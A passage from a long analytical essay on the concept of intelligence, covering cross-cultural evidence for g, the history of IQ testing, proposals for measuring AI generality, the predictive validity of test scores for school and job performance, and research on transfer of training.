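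This result supports part of what Fix says. The tests don't create the correlations among reasoning, language and spatial skill, but the decision to test only those abilities affects who counts as intelligent. If a psychologist added an athletic score that was unrelated to the mental score and gave the two equal weight, the combined score would correlate with the original one at only 0.71, and many people's ranks would change. The psychologist could defend leaving athletics out because it doesn't correlate with the rest. But that defines "intelligence" as the abilities that correlate, so finding that they correlate is no longer a discovery.

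### Tests in other cultures

What people are used to also affects their scores. Gatley cites a 1979 study by Robert Serpell, who asked English and Zambian children to do the same task with different materials. The English children did better with pencil and paper, while the Zambian children did better with wire, which they were used to working with. The two groups did equally well with clay. A researcher who had tested them only with pencil and paper would have wrongly concluded that the English children were better at the task itself.

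If the general factor were a product of Western schooling and ideas, it should be weak or absent elsewhere. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) ran a factor analysis on each set of test results they found from countries that were neither Western nor industrialised. Russell Warne's university, UVU, reports that they deliberately chose places where a culture-specific trait would be least likely to appear. A general factor appeared in 94 of 97 samples. According to RIOT IQ's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), on a test company's website, 71 samples clearly had one factor. The other 26 had several factors at first, but in 23 of them those factors were correlated enough to yield a general one. The general factor was about as strong as in Western samples.

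This is good evidence that positive correlations among mental tests aren't peculiar to the West. It is less helpful on the choice of tests, because in many of the samples people had taken translated or adapted Western tests or school examinations. It also doesn't show that comparisons between countries are fair. A general factor could appear among both Zambian and English children tested on paper, even if using paper put the Zambian children at a disadvantage.

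A stronger test would include skills that local people value and Western psychologists do not usually measure. In a study published in 2001, Robert Sternberg and colleagues tested 85 children in a Kenyan village on their knowledge of herbal medicines, which families there used regularly. Children who knew more about the medicines tended to do slightly worse on vocabulary tests. Sternberg suggested that some families put more effort into school and others into traditional skills, so children who learned more of one learned less of the other. The study shows that the correlations can depend on what a community gives its children the chance to learn. However, it is a single small study of one kind of knowledge, and it does not refute the general factor.

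Warne answers the charge that intelligence is a Western concept by arguing that *g* comes from statistics and does not depend on how anyone defines "intelligence". RIOT IQ sets out this argument, which is correct but limited, because it defends *g* by separating it from the word that people dispute. Warne and Burningham seem to accept this. According to Fradera, who wrote about their study for the British Psychological Society, they doubt that people around the world will ever agree on what "intelligence" means.

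### Where the category came from

The historian Kurt Danziger argued in *Naming the Mind* (1997) that psychologists' categories have a history and are not simply labels for things that had always existed. Intelligence is one of his main examples, and the history of intelligence testing largely supports his argument.

Alfred Binet set out to identify which Paris schoolchildren needed special classes, not to measure a trait that everyone has. The French authorities wanted a way to do this, and doctors could not agree on what words like "imbecile" meant. Binet and Théodore Simon published a set of graded tasks in 1905 and revised it by checking the results against other evidence, such as teachers' opinions. By 1911 they were also using it to rank ordinary children, and wrote that those who are first in school are likely to be first in life.

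In the United States, Henry Goddard used intelligence tests to declare 3% of the population "feebleminded", and thought these people should live apart from society and perhaps be sterilised. Gatley reports that 33 states passed laws allowing sterilisation and that doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people in mental institutions. In Britain, Cyril Burt's belief in fixed limits to intelligence influenced the selection of children for different schools at 11.

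Test designers built some of the properties of IQ into the tests. Akbay describes how Lewis Terman at Stanford adapted Binet's scale for Americans, at first using mostly white, middle-class children in California and leaving out those born abroad. He chose questions of suitable difficulty, and the scores came out close to a bell curve. By 1937 he and Maud Merrill admitted that they had to assume the curve to make the scale. They also dropped questions that favoured one sex, so their test is not evidence that boys and girls are equally intelligent on average.

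Wechsler changed the scale again because a child's IQ on Terman's test could rise without any change in their position among children of the same age. A child who stayed two standard deviations below the average for their age would score 76 at age six, 81 at ten and 84 at fourteen. Wechsler instead defined IQ by a person's distance from the average of their own age group, which keeps the average and spread of scores the same at every age, however people's abilities change.

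Test designers choose the average, spread and shape of the distribution of test scores, but these choices don't determine which people will score well or make vocabulary correlate with copying block patterns. Psychologists can strengthen the correlations by dropping questions that correlate weakly with the rest, but a general factor also appeared in the Woodcock-Johnson test and Piaget's tasks, whose designers were not trying to produce one.

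More fundamentally, Akbay argues that the tests never had an independent standard. Early instruments for measuring heat also responded to air pressure, and physicists gradually corrected them as they came to understand temperature better. Designers of IQ tests instead checked new tests against old ones, or against school marks, which depend on similar skills. Wechsler criticised this practice but later used it himself. Akbay calls the result "degenerate bootstrapping", because the tests became more reliable while researchers learned little about intelligence.

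Brain research might provide an independent standard. In 1988 Richard Haier scanned people while they solved Raven's matrices and found that the brains of those with higher scores used less energy, as if they were more efficient. But a 2013 study found that when a task is hard, the relevant networks are more active in people with high IQs. Akbay thinks such work can progress only if researchers stop judging every brain measure by how well it matches IQ. That may be too strict, because the first thermometers also had to agree roughly with what felt hot or cold before people could use them to correct their impressions.

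The claim about history is therefore mostly true. It explains why the test measures quickness with words but not quickness in handling frightened horses. But it doesn't show that the correlations are unreal, because a category with a shameful origin can still describe something real. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers still use.

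### Should schools drop the word?

Jane Gatley, who used to teach in English schools, thinks that teachers should avoid the word "intelligent" just as they avoid "stupid". She asks what a concept is for and whether it does that job without causing too much harm, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. Schools use intelligence to select pupils and to decide who needs extra help. Gatley doesn't claim that intelligence is unreal, but she argues that testing it hurts the children who score badly and disguises social advantage as natural ability.

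Gatley considers several replacements. One is to let teachers judge who has a talent for theoretical subjects, but this gives their prejudices more room. Another is Gardner's set of separate intelligences, but she points out that a child with a low score in one will probably have low scores in most of the others. The philosopher Catherine Malabou suggests treating intelligence as something that belongs to whole communities, but this would be no use for deciding which child needs help. Gatley concludes that schools should ask how good a pupil is at a particular thing. If a girl who wants to study medicine does badly in a science test, her teacher can discuss what went wrong and how to improve, whereas a bad result in an intelligence test implies that she is the wrong sort of person.

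This is a reasonable argument about how to talk to children, but it is weaker on selection. Science test scores depend heavily on teaching, so a clever child at a bad school may do worse on a science test than on a reasoning test. Gatley notes large racial gaps in SAT scores in North Carolina, but tests of competence could easily show similar gaps. Her objection to Gardner also relies on different abilities being correlated. If they weren't, his scheme would do what she wants, and far fewer children would come near the bottom in everything. The argument for dropping the word "intelligence" from schools therefore partly supports the view that the word refers to something real.

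### What the term means for machines

In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless in discussions of AI. He made an exception for *g*, which he compared to horsepower, a useful measurement that doesn't explain how a car moves. He objected that definitions of artificial general intelligence are either circular, like "smarter than humans in every way", or describe a magical power to solve any problem. Pinker would define intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, so a clever play in basketball is a stupid one if the player is trying to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and predicted better gadgets but no all-purpose algorithm.

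This conclusion doesn't follow, because a single way of learning may produce the different behaviours that different goals require, as AlphaZero's did for chess, Go and shogi. Pinker also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs. People now use its successors for both, so machines can be much broader than gadgets. He is right, though, that "general" means very little until someone specifies the goals and environments.

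Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, try to specify them. They suggest that AI researchers should measure a model's generality instead of asking whether it is intelligent. They define generality as the model's average performance over all the tasks it might be given, weighted by how likely each one is. Researchers don't have to test every task, since averaging over 100 independent tasks makes the error about ten times smaller than testing one. But someone still has to choose the weights. A hospital and a software company would choose different ones and might rank the same models differently, so this measure has Fix's problem too.

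They separate generality from two further assumptions, stability and realism. Stability is the assumption that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence. Realism is the assumption that a model succeeds at many tasks because of some general capacity within it. In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on a fixed list of handball and badminton, and it can't play polo. The second looks for "athletic intelligence" and fails because the three sports make incompatible demands. The third simply trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds, and the robot's learning transfers flexibly between them.

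The thought experiment assumes its result. If the demands were incompatible, the successful engineer should have had trouble too. And something that transfers flexibly between three sports sounds rather like athletic intelligence. Dhar and colleagues have a better argument in reply to people who say intelligence is real. They accept that it may be, but say evaluators don't need to assume it, because tasks with overlapping demands would produce the same correlations. That is a good reason to leave intelligence out of a scoring system, but it doesn't settle whether the capacity exists.

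Their own measure has a technical problem as well. An average can hide whether a model fails at hard tasks or at easy ones, so they also propose a score that depends on difficulty:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, and Γ = 1/S

- h is the difficulty of a task.
- ψ(h) is the model's average success at that difficulty.
- h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks at which it succeeds.
- S is how widely its successes are spread over different difficulties.
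- Γ, the Greek letter gamma, is its generality.

Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder. S is 0.82 for the first and 2.31 for the second, so their generality scores are about 1.22 and 0.43. The second model solves everything the first does and more, but its score is only about a third as high. The formula gives higher scores to more predictable models, and predictability is useful to know, but it isn't what most people mean by generality.

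In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that the search for a single intelligence score is hopeless, because for any formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will be an equally plausible one that gives a very different number. They would therefore drop the usual scale from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and we can't infer much about overall ability from either mistake.

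Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that there is no neutral way to weigh poetry against protein folding. This rules out a complete ranking but not every comparison. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it will never rank lower, whatever weights anyone chooses. And if abilities are strongly correlated, most reasonable weightings will give similar rankings even when neither system is better at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say the correlations are poor and cite Gardner, but Visser's results show that most of Gardner's intelligences are closely related in people.

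An IQ test can stand in for a wide range of abilities in people only because those abilities are correlated in people, and the correlations may be different in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can already beat the average person on such tests. To infer from a model's score what else it can do, researchers would have to find out which abilities are correlated in models.

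## How well test scores predict success at school and work

Predictive validity is the correlation between intelligence test scores and later outcomes such as grades or job performance. It is high for school and much lower for work, where the main estimates differ by a factor of more than two. Psychologists usually cite these correlations in reply to critics, who often say that the tests predict little except how people do on other tests. If the critics are right, it hardly matters what causes the general factor.

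### School and income

In 2007 the psychologist Ian Deary and colleagues published a study of more than 70,000 English children who had taken reasoning tests at 11 and national examinations at 16. The general factor in the tests, *g*, correlated at 0.81 with the general factor in the exam results. Of the children with average ability at 11, 58% got at least five good passes, compared with 91% of those one standard deviation above average and 16% of those one standard deviation below. *g* accounted for 59% of the variance in mathematics results but 18% in art and design.

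Intelligence tests predict ordinary school grades less well than they predict a factor drawn from many exams. A 2015 meta-analysis by Bettina Roth and colleagues, covering about 105,000 pupils in 240 samples, found a correlation of 0.54 between grades and intelligence test scores after corrections. Teachers' grades may also depend on whether a pupil hands in homework, which reasoning tests don't measure.

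Test scores also correlate with speed of learning. *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection* (Lubinski, 2025) cites a 1922 report that the top 5% of first-year students at major American universities could learn five times as much academic material as the bottom 5% in the same time. Twelve-year-olds who score as well on the SAT as the average college-bound high school senior can complete a full high school course in three weeks, and they later earn doctorates at ten times the usual rate. These results fit the view that intelligence is one general ability, but a 12-year-old with such a score already knows far more words and mathematics than her classmates, so she may learn faster because she has less left to learn.

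Richardson and Norgate (2015), in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, object that school results are a poor check on the tests because the two are so alike. Since Binet, designers have considered what schools teach and require when choosing questions, so tests and exams are "different versions of the same test". Deary's results fit this objection quite well, since mathematics resembles a reasoning test more than art does, but they also fit the view that mathematics needs more reasoning. Either way, the tests clearly predict who will do well at school. Richardson and Norgate object only to treating this as independent proof of what the tests measure.

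Test scores predict income much less well. Tarmo Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis found a correlation of about 0.2 between earlier test scores and income, which means that scores account for about 4% of the variance in income. It concluded that intelligence was not a much better predictor of success than parents' social position or school grades. Part of the correlation may arise because many well-paid jobs are open only to people with good school results. Byington and Felps (2010) argue that organisations also give more training and support to people whose credentials reflect high test scores, and that these people then perform better because of the training.

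### Two corrections

Job performance looks like a more independent check, since few jobs resemble an intelligence test. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) reviewed 85 years of research and concluded that general mental ability is the best predictor of performance for people with no experience of the job, with a correlation of 0.51. That figure came from Hunter's analysis of 515 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service used for decades. The average observed correlation in jobs of medium complexity was only 0.28, before two corrections raised it to 0.51.

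The first is for unreliable measures of performance. Most studies rely on supervisors' ratings, and when two supervisors rate the same workers, their ratings correlate at only about 0.5 or 0.6. If some of a rating is just noise, a test can't predict that part, and the observed correlation will be too low. The correction is:

corrected r = r ÷ √(reliability)

With an observed correlation of 0.25 and a reliability of 0.60, this gives 0.25 ÷ 0.775 = 0.32.

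The second is for range restriction, the problem that Guilford had with his university students. If a firm hires only people with high scores, its workers will differ less in ability than its applicants did, so the correlation among them will be too low. The usual correction is:

corrected r = Ur ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

- r is the correlation among the workers, after the correction for unreliable ratings.
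- U is the standard deviation of the applicants' test scores divided by that of the workers' scores.

If U is 1.5, a correlation of 0.32 becomes 0.46. The table shows what different assumptions do to the same observed correlation of 0.25.

| Reliability of ratings | No range restriction | U = 1.06 | U = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

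Both corrections are mathematically sound, but researchers rarely have all the information they need to apply them. Most of the original studies did not report the reliability of their ratings or the spread of applicants' scores, so researchers took averages from the few that did or borrowed figures from elsewhere. It is also debatable whether all disagreement between supervisors is error. One supervisor may see how a nurse treats patients while another sees how she keeps records, and both may be right. Richardson and Norgate point out that ratings by the same supervisor on different occasions agree much better, with a reliability of about 0.86, which would justify a much smaller correction.

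### Why the estimate fell

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that psychologists had greatly overcorrected for range restriction. They include themselves in this criticism because they had used and taught the same methods.

Their argument depends on how firms choose workers. About 80% of the studies behind the figure of 0.51 tested people who already had the job and had been hired in some other way, such as by interview. Suppose a firm takes the best half of its applicants. If it chooses them by the test itself, the standard deviation of their scores falls to 0.60 of its original value, a 64% loss of variance. If it chooses them by an interview that correlates with the test at 0.5, the loss of variance is 0.5² × 64%, or 16%. The standard deviation then falls only to √0.84, or about 0.92, of its original value,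 and U is about 1.09. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation between different hiring methods much above 0.5, so they think most studies of existing workers need a correction of 10% at most.

Hunter had used a U of 1.5. He had no scores for applicants, so he pooled workers from all the jobs and treated them as the applicants for each one. But people who apply to be biologists have more similar scores than the whole workforce. Firms would have had to turn most applicants away and hire by a method that correlated with the test at about 0.9 to produce a U of 1.5. In a later set of 264 studies with the same battery, U was only 1.06.

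Sackett and colleagues therefore corrected only for unreliable ratings. They combined both sets of American studies with research from Britain and the rest of Europe, and estimated the correlation at 0.31. The correlations were higher for structured interviews (0.42), in which every applicant answers the same questions, and for tests of job knowledge (0.40).

These studies were mostly old, so Sackett, Demeke and colleagues looked at research from this century. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples totaling 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was 0.16, which rose to 0.22 after correction.

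If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that someone who scores above the median has a 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π chance of also performing above the median, with the angle in radians. The last column of the next table shows the share of all applicants who would perform worse than the average hire if an employer hired the top tenth of scorers.

| Estimate | Correlation | Above-median scorers who perform above the median | Applicants beaten by an average hire from the top tenth |
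|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 67% | 81% |
| Sackett and colleagues, older studies | 0.31 | 60% | 71% |
| Sackett and colleagues, recent studies | 0.22 | 57% | 65% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. Even the lowest estimate could be useful to an army that recruits thousands of people, although a manager can learn very little from it about one applicant.

### The critics' replies

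Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the advice not to correct studies of existing workers for their narrower range of scores. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* adds that, besides hiring, the range narrows when firms dismiss people who fail their probation or promote the best performers out of the job, and when some of the strongest applicants turn down offers.

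These effects are real, and Sackett and colleagues accept that their estimate may be somewhat low. They preferred that risk to what they thought would be a large overestimate. If the missing correction is 10%, their estimate rises from 0.31 to 0.34. The critics would need much stronger selection than that to bring the estimate back to 0.51.

Some think even 0.51 is too low. Hunter, Schmidt and Le argued in 2006 that psychologists had used the formula for direct selection when they needed one for indirect selection, and that earlier work had therefore underestimated the correlation by about 25%. But even a better formula depends on an accurate figure for the spread of applicants' scores, and Sackett and colleagues mainly object that Hunter's figure was wrong.

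Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, offer an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. They analysed 649 correlations between ability and performance from four periods and found that the correlations fell sharply over time, both before and after corrections. In the most extreme comparison, ability accounted for 42.3% of the variance in performance in the old corrected data and 2.6% in the recent data. They attribute the fall to more employers demanding degrees, which makes the applicants for any one job more alike before anyone tests them.

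If they are right, 0.22 may be a fair estimate for an employer choosing among today's applicants, but it understates how much ability would matter if people took jobs at random. For example, school marks in mathematics are probably a poor guide to which mathematics professors do the best research, because nearly all of them had excellent marks. That doesn't mean someone who failed mathematics at school would do just as well.

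### Can supervisors judge good work?

Richardson and Norgate doubt that supervisors' ratings are accurate enough to show how well test scores predict job performance. A worker's height, looks and ethnic background can influence ratings, and supervisors often disagree about what good work is. Richardson and Norgate cite a meta-analysis of salespeople in which general ability correlated at 0.40 with supervisors' ratings but only 0.04 with actual sales. Supervisors may have rated clever people highly even when they didn't sell much. But sales also depend on territory and luck, so they are an imperfect measure too.

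Work samples avoid some of these problems. In a work sample, a mechanic might find the fault in an engine while an examiner scores each step. Hunter (1986), in *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance*, reports that ability predicts work samples better than it predicts ratings. We would not expect this if ability predicted ratings only because supervisors like clever people. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, used 630 study samples and included production records and work samples as well as ratings. They found that ability consistently predicted performance. Richardson and Norgate themselves cite a correlation of 0.33 between ability and work samples, which is no lower than the usual uncorrected figure for ratings.

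The work-sample results answer the objection that the correlation reflects only supervisors' opinions. But a work sample is still a kind of test, so it shows what people can do while an examiner watches, not how hard they usually work.

Another common claim is that ability matters more in complex jobs, as one would expect if it helps people solve unfamiliar problems. Hunter's observed correlations were 0.20 for simple jobs, 0.27 for medium ones and 0.30 for complex ones. Richardson and Norgate say that this pattern largely disappears in newer studies with the same battery, where the correlations are 0.18, 0.21 and 0.25. They still rise with complexity, but the differences are small, so ability apparently matters only a little less in simple jobs than in complex ones.

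### Ability and job knowledge

How ability helps people perform is more relevant to the main dispute than how much it helps. One apprentice electrician may outperform another by reasoning better about a strange fault or by having learned more about wiring. Hunter (1983), in *A Causal Analysis of Cognitive Ability, Job Knowledge, Job Performance*, used path models to separate these possibilities in data from 14 studies. A path model divides a correlation into a direct effect and an effect that passes through another variable, in this case job knowledge.

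In his 1986 paper, Hunter reported correlations of 0.80 between ability and job knowledge in civilian jobs, and between job knowledge and performance. If ability helped only by increasing knowledge, its correlation with performance would be 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, and any correlation above that would need another explanation. Hunter concluded that much of ability's predictive power comes from its connection with knowledge, though his models also allow ability to affect performance directly.

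Correlations of 0.80 are extremely high for this field, and lower ones give a different result. Sackett and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.48 between ability and tests of job knowledge. They estimate that job knowledge correlates 0.40 with job performance and that ability correlates 0.31. With these figures, the direct effect of ability would be (0.31 − 0.48 × 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.48²), or about 0.15, and the other 0.16 would pass through knowledge. This rough calculation probably understates the role of knowledge, since a short written test misses much of what a good electrician knows.

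*The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* (2005) found a larger role for knowledge. In this experiment, 200 undergraduates took an ability test and a job-knowledge test, then worked as truck dispatchers in a computer simulation. The knowledge test predicted their performance better than the ability test did, and knowledge accounted for the effect of ability on performance.

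Someone who thinks intelligence consists of learned procedures can cite these results as support, because the people who do a job well are mostly those who have learned how to do it. Richardson and Norgate add a study of more than a thousand star analysts on Wall Street, in which those who moved to another firm tended to do worse at once and for a long time afterwards. Their general ability presumably hadn't changed, but they no longer had their old colleagues or much use for what they knew about how their old firm worked.

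People who believe in a core ability can also cite these path models as support. Workers have to learn their jobs, and in Hunter's data those with higher test scores had learned more. On this reading, ability improves job performance by helping people acquire job knowledge.

To decide between these readings, researchers need to know why high scorers learn more. High scorers may have started with more relevant knowledge, so it helps to measure knowledge before training. In *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents*, Ree, Carretta and Teachout included trainees' prior job knowledge as well as *g* in their model. If trainees who start with equal knowledge of flying still learn at different speeds, prior knowledge of flying can't be the reason. But some trainees may have better general study habits, such as testing themselves after reading a manual, and these are learned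 procedures too.

Among 10,088 people in 31 American military occupations, experience made almost no difference to how strongly test scores predicted performance. If ability only helped people through the early stages, its advantage should have shrunk as everyone gained experience, as it seems to in chess. The result counts against the idea that slower learners simply catch up, but it doesn't show whether faster learners have a better general mechanism or a larger stock of procedures that help with learning.

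### Prediction and the single cause

Richardson and Norgate suggest a third explanation: the general factor may be partly emotional. Confident people may do better both on tests and at work, while anxiety and money worries may hold others back in both. They cite a correlation of −0.33 between test anxiety and performance, though some of this may arise because doing badly on tests makes people anxious about them. If confidence did explain most of the correlations, the general factor would have a single cause other than problem-solving ability.

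Which abilities predict success might be more informative than how strongly they predict it. If *g* were the only thing that mattered, narrower abilities such as spatial reasoning should add nothing to predictions based on *g*. Earlier research seemed to find this, but Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, argue that narrow abilities are valid predictors whose contribution previous studies missed. Even if narrow abilities added nothing, that would not prove that *g* is a single cause, because Thomson's model of many independent elements has no narrow abilities either.

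How well a test predicts performance cannot by itself establish or refute a single cause, because Thomson's model and a single-cause model can produce the same correlations. Suppose a reasoning test draws on 64% of Thomson's elements and the mental side of a job draws on 49%. By his formula, the two correlate at 0.56. If the mental side accounts for 30% of the variance in job performance, and unrelated things such as effort and luck account for the rest, the test will correlate with performance at 0.56 × √0.30, or about 0.31. Now suppose instead that a single cause lies behind both, with a loading of 0.8 for the test and 0.7 for the mental side of the job. The correlations are again 0.56 and 0.31. Under either model, lowering the mental share of performance from 30% to 15% reduces the test's correlation with performance to 0.22, and raising it to 83% increases the correlation to 0.51.

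## Whether skill learned in one domain carries over to others

Schools used to teach Latin partly because teachers thought it trained the mind, as lifting weights trains the body. They expected a pupil who had exercised her memory and judgement on Latin grammar to be better at law or business afterwards, even if she never read Latin again. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for the effect of learning one task on performance of another. They call it near transfer if the tasks are similar and far transfer if they are not.

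If people have a general faculty that practice can strengthen, exercising it on one task should improve their performance on all others. The learned-procedures view predicts transfer only where two tasks use the same procedures. Learning long division helps with converting fractions to decimals, which requires long division, but it should not help with chess. People might also have a general ability that practice cannot change. That ability would make both Latin and law easier to learn, but learning Latin would not make law any easier.

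### Identical elements

The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth were among the first to test whether skill carries over. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), they describe an experiment in which people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s* until they were much faster, and were tested before and after on other kinds of word. In another experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They became much more accurate with practice, but nearly all of them improved less on other shapes than on rectangles like the ones they had practised on.

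Even judging areas did not seem to be a single skill. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and only 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, a gap like that could easily arise by chance among 90 pairs of neighbouring sizes, so the two psychologists counted the large gaps. Four of the six sets of results they checked had far too many for chance to explain.

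After training people to estimate the areas of rectangles, Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only where two tasks have identical elements. For example, someone judging a triangle can use her old skill by comparing it with a rectangle whose area she learned was 49. If she has noticed that she usually guesses too low, she can correct for this with any shape.

These experiments are strong evidence against a faculty of "observation" or "attention" that any exercise improves. They are weaker evidence about reasoning, which marking letters hardly requires. They also measured only how well people did on the new task, and the two psychologists admitted that training might instead help people improve faster at it. The psychologists found further support in unpublished results from Columbia University, where scores on different tests hardly correlated. That support no longer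 holds, because the Columbia students, like Guilford's, were probably too alike in ability for the correlations to show clearly.

### Text editors

Thorndike never said precisely what an element was. Mark Singley and John Anderson proposed that it is a production rule, the if-then unit of Anderson's theory of skill. In *The transfer of text-editing skill*, Singley and Anderson (1985) taught one or two line editors to people who had never used a computer. In a line editor, the user types commands to change particular lines. The same people then learned a screen editor, which shows a page of text and lets the user move around in it. People who knew one line editor learned the other more easily, and their experience also helped them with the screen editor. They took less time, pressed fewer keys and left fewer errors.

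To correct a misspelled word in a text editor, a user has to find the next correction, decide what kind of change it needs, go to the right place and type a command. All editors share the rules for deciding what to do and differ mainly in the rules for commands. Suppose a line editor takes 100 rules, a screen editor takes 80, and they have 60 in common. Someone who knows the line editor already has 60 of the 80 rules for the screen editor, so she should save about 75% of the learning time. Someone going the other way should save only 60%. If skill came from a general faculty, we would have no reason to expect these particular amounts.

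*Transfer between text editors* (1987) reports that a similar model successfully predicted how long people would need to learn two screen editors. The editors were almost identical, except that in one the user gave the verb first ("delete, word") and in the other the noun. Singley and Anderson extended their theory to calculus in *The transfer of cognitive skill* (1989), where some of the transfer came from knowledge of facts as well as from rules.

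The weak point is that researchers write the rules themselves, so the number of rules two tasks share depends on how finely the researchers divide the tasks. Taatgen, a cognitive scientist at the University of Groningen, divides them much more finely. His elements move or compare single pieces of information, whatever the information is about, and people combine them into larger units that they can reuse in other tasks. He reports that this predicts the amount of transfer between text editors better than Singley and Anderson's rules do. But almost any two tasks will share some elements this small. A stock of units that people use in every kind of task is quite close to a core ability, except that people have to learn the larger units.

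### Working memory, chess and music

Working memory correlates strongly with reasoning, so many psychologists hoped that training it would make people more intelligent. In a typical programme, people memorise sequences of items, and the sequences get longer as they improve. Other researchers have tried chess, music lessons and video games.

These studies usually express the benefit in standard deviations, so a benefit of 0.2 corresponds to 3 IQ points. The choice of comparison group matters because people who have trained for weeks may try harder in the final test if they expect to do well, and *Up, down, and all around?* adds that they may also be more alert or motivated. Better studies therefore use active controls, who spend the same weeks on some other demanding activity.

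Melby-Lervag, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* gives the average benefits against active controls as about 0.8 on the trained tasks, 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on reading, arithmetic and tests of verbal and nonverbal ability. Studies in which working memory improved more did not show larger benefits on these more distant tests, as they should have if a bigger working memory made people reason better.

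*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) brought together meta-analyses of several kinds of training. The table shows the average benefits before any correction for unpublished results, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Training | Measured on | All studies | Active controls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Other memory tasks | 0.32 (99) | 0.25 (62) |
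| Working memory | Distant tasks | 0.12 (119) | 0.03 (70) |
| Music | Distant tasks | 0.19 (36) | 0.03 (18) |
| Chess | Distant tasks | 0.13 (9) | 0.05 (3) |
| Action video games, adults | Distant tasks | 0.08 (32) | 0.10 (25) |
| Other video games, adults | Distant tasks | 0.15 (16) | 0.03 (6) |

The working memory result is fairly precise, since the true average could plausibly be as high as 0.07, or about one IQ point, but not much higher. The chess result is much less certain because it comes from only three studies, and the true effect could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.25. Action games are the only case in the table where active controls did not reduce the benefit, but the benefit disappeared when Sala and colleagues allowed for unpublished studies that had found none.

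Even near transfer may not mean that memory capacity has grown. In a 1980 study, a student known as SF practised repeating lists of digits for more than 230 hours and went from recalling 7 digits to recalling 79. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as race times. When the experimenters gave him letters instead, he could remember only about six.

These results are evidence against a general faculty that training can improve, but they are weaker evidence against mutualism. Its 16-ability simulation implied that a lasting improvement in one ability would eventually raise each of the others by a sixth as much. If working-memory training really improves memory by 0.25, other abilities should gain about 0.04, which is almost exactly what the studies found. That gain was too small to distinguish from zero in these studies, and most of them tested people as soon as the training ended,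 before the benefit had time to spread.

Some researchers dispute the null results. *Near and far transfer* reanalyses a later meta-analysis of music training by Sala and Gobet, and argues that it left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the active controls. After correcting this, the reanalysis found a significant benefit. It is also unclear how much active controls matter. When other researchers compared active and passive control groups within the same 42 studies, they found no meaningful difference. Researchers who use active controls may find smaller benefits because they are also more careful in other ways.

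Research published since the start of 2025 is also mixed. *Effects of music training on executive functions in preschool children* found average benefits of 0.35 for working memory and 0.23 for flexible thinking. This is the best recent evidence for wider effects, but learning a song requires a child to hold the tune in mind and switch between parts, so the transfer may not be very far. Among older adults, *Musical Instrument Practice as Sensorimotor and Motor–Cognitive Skill Training in Healthy Aging* describes a trial in which piano lessons did not improve hearing, thinking or everyday tasks more than listening to music did. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* reviewed eight trials with people who had mild cognitive impairment. When it excluded trials with a high risk of bias, both near and far transfer immediately after training were close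 to zero.

Sala and colleagues conclude that the failure of skills to generalise is "an invariant of human cognition". That conclusion is too strong, because many of the training programmes they reviewed lasted only about ten hours.

### A year of school

A year of school, which is about a thousand hours, seems to raise IQ. The effect is hard to measure because people who do well on intelligence tests also tend to stay in education longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people that tried to account for this in different ways.

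| What the studies compared | Gain in IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| People with the same earlier test score who then had more or less education | 1.20 |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 2.06 |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 |

The figure of 5.23 comes from children aged about ten, many of whom took tests of reading, arithmetic or other school subjects. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether these gains last into adulthood.

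The figure of 1.20 may be too high for a different reason. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* points to errors in the earlier test. If two boys score 100 at age 11 and only one goes to university, he was probably the abler of the two all along, and the test happened to underestimate him. Suppose that education has no effect at all, that ability correlates with years of education at 0.5, and that the early test has a reliability of 0.8. After controlling for the early test, education will still seem to predict later ability with a weight of:

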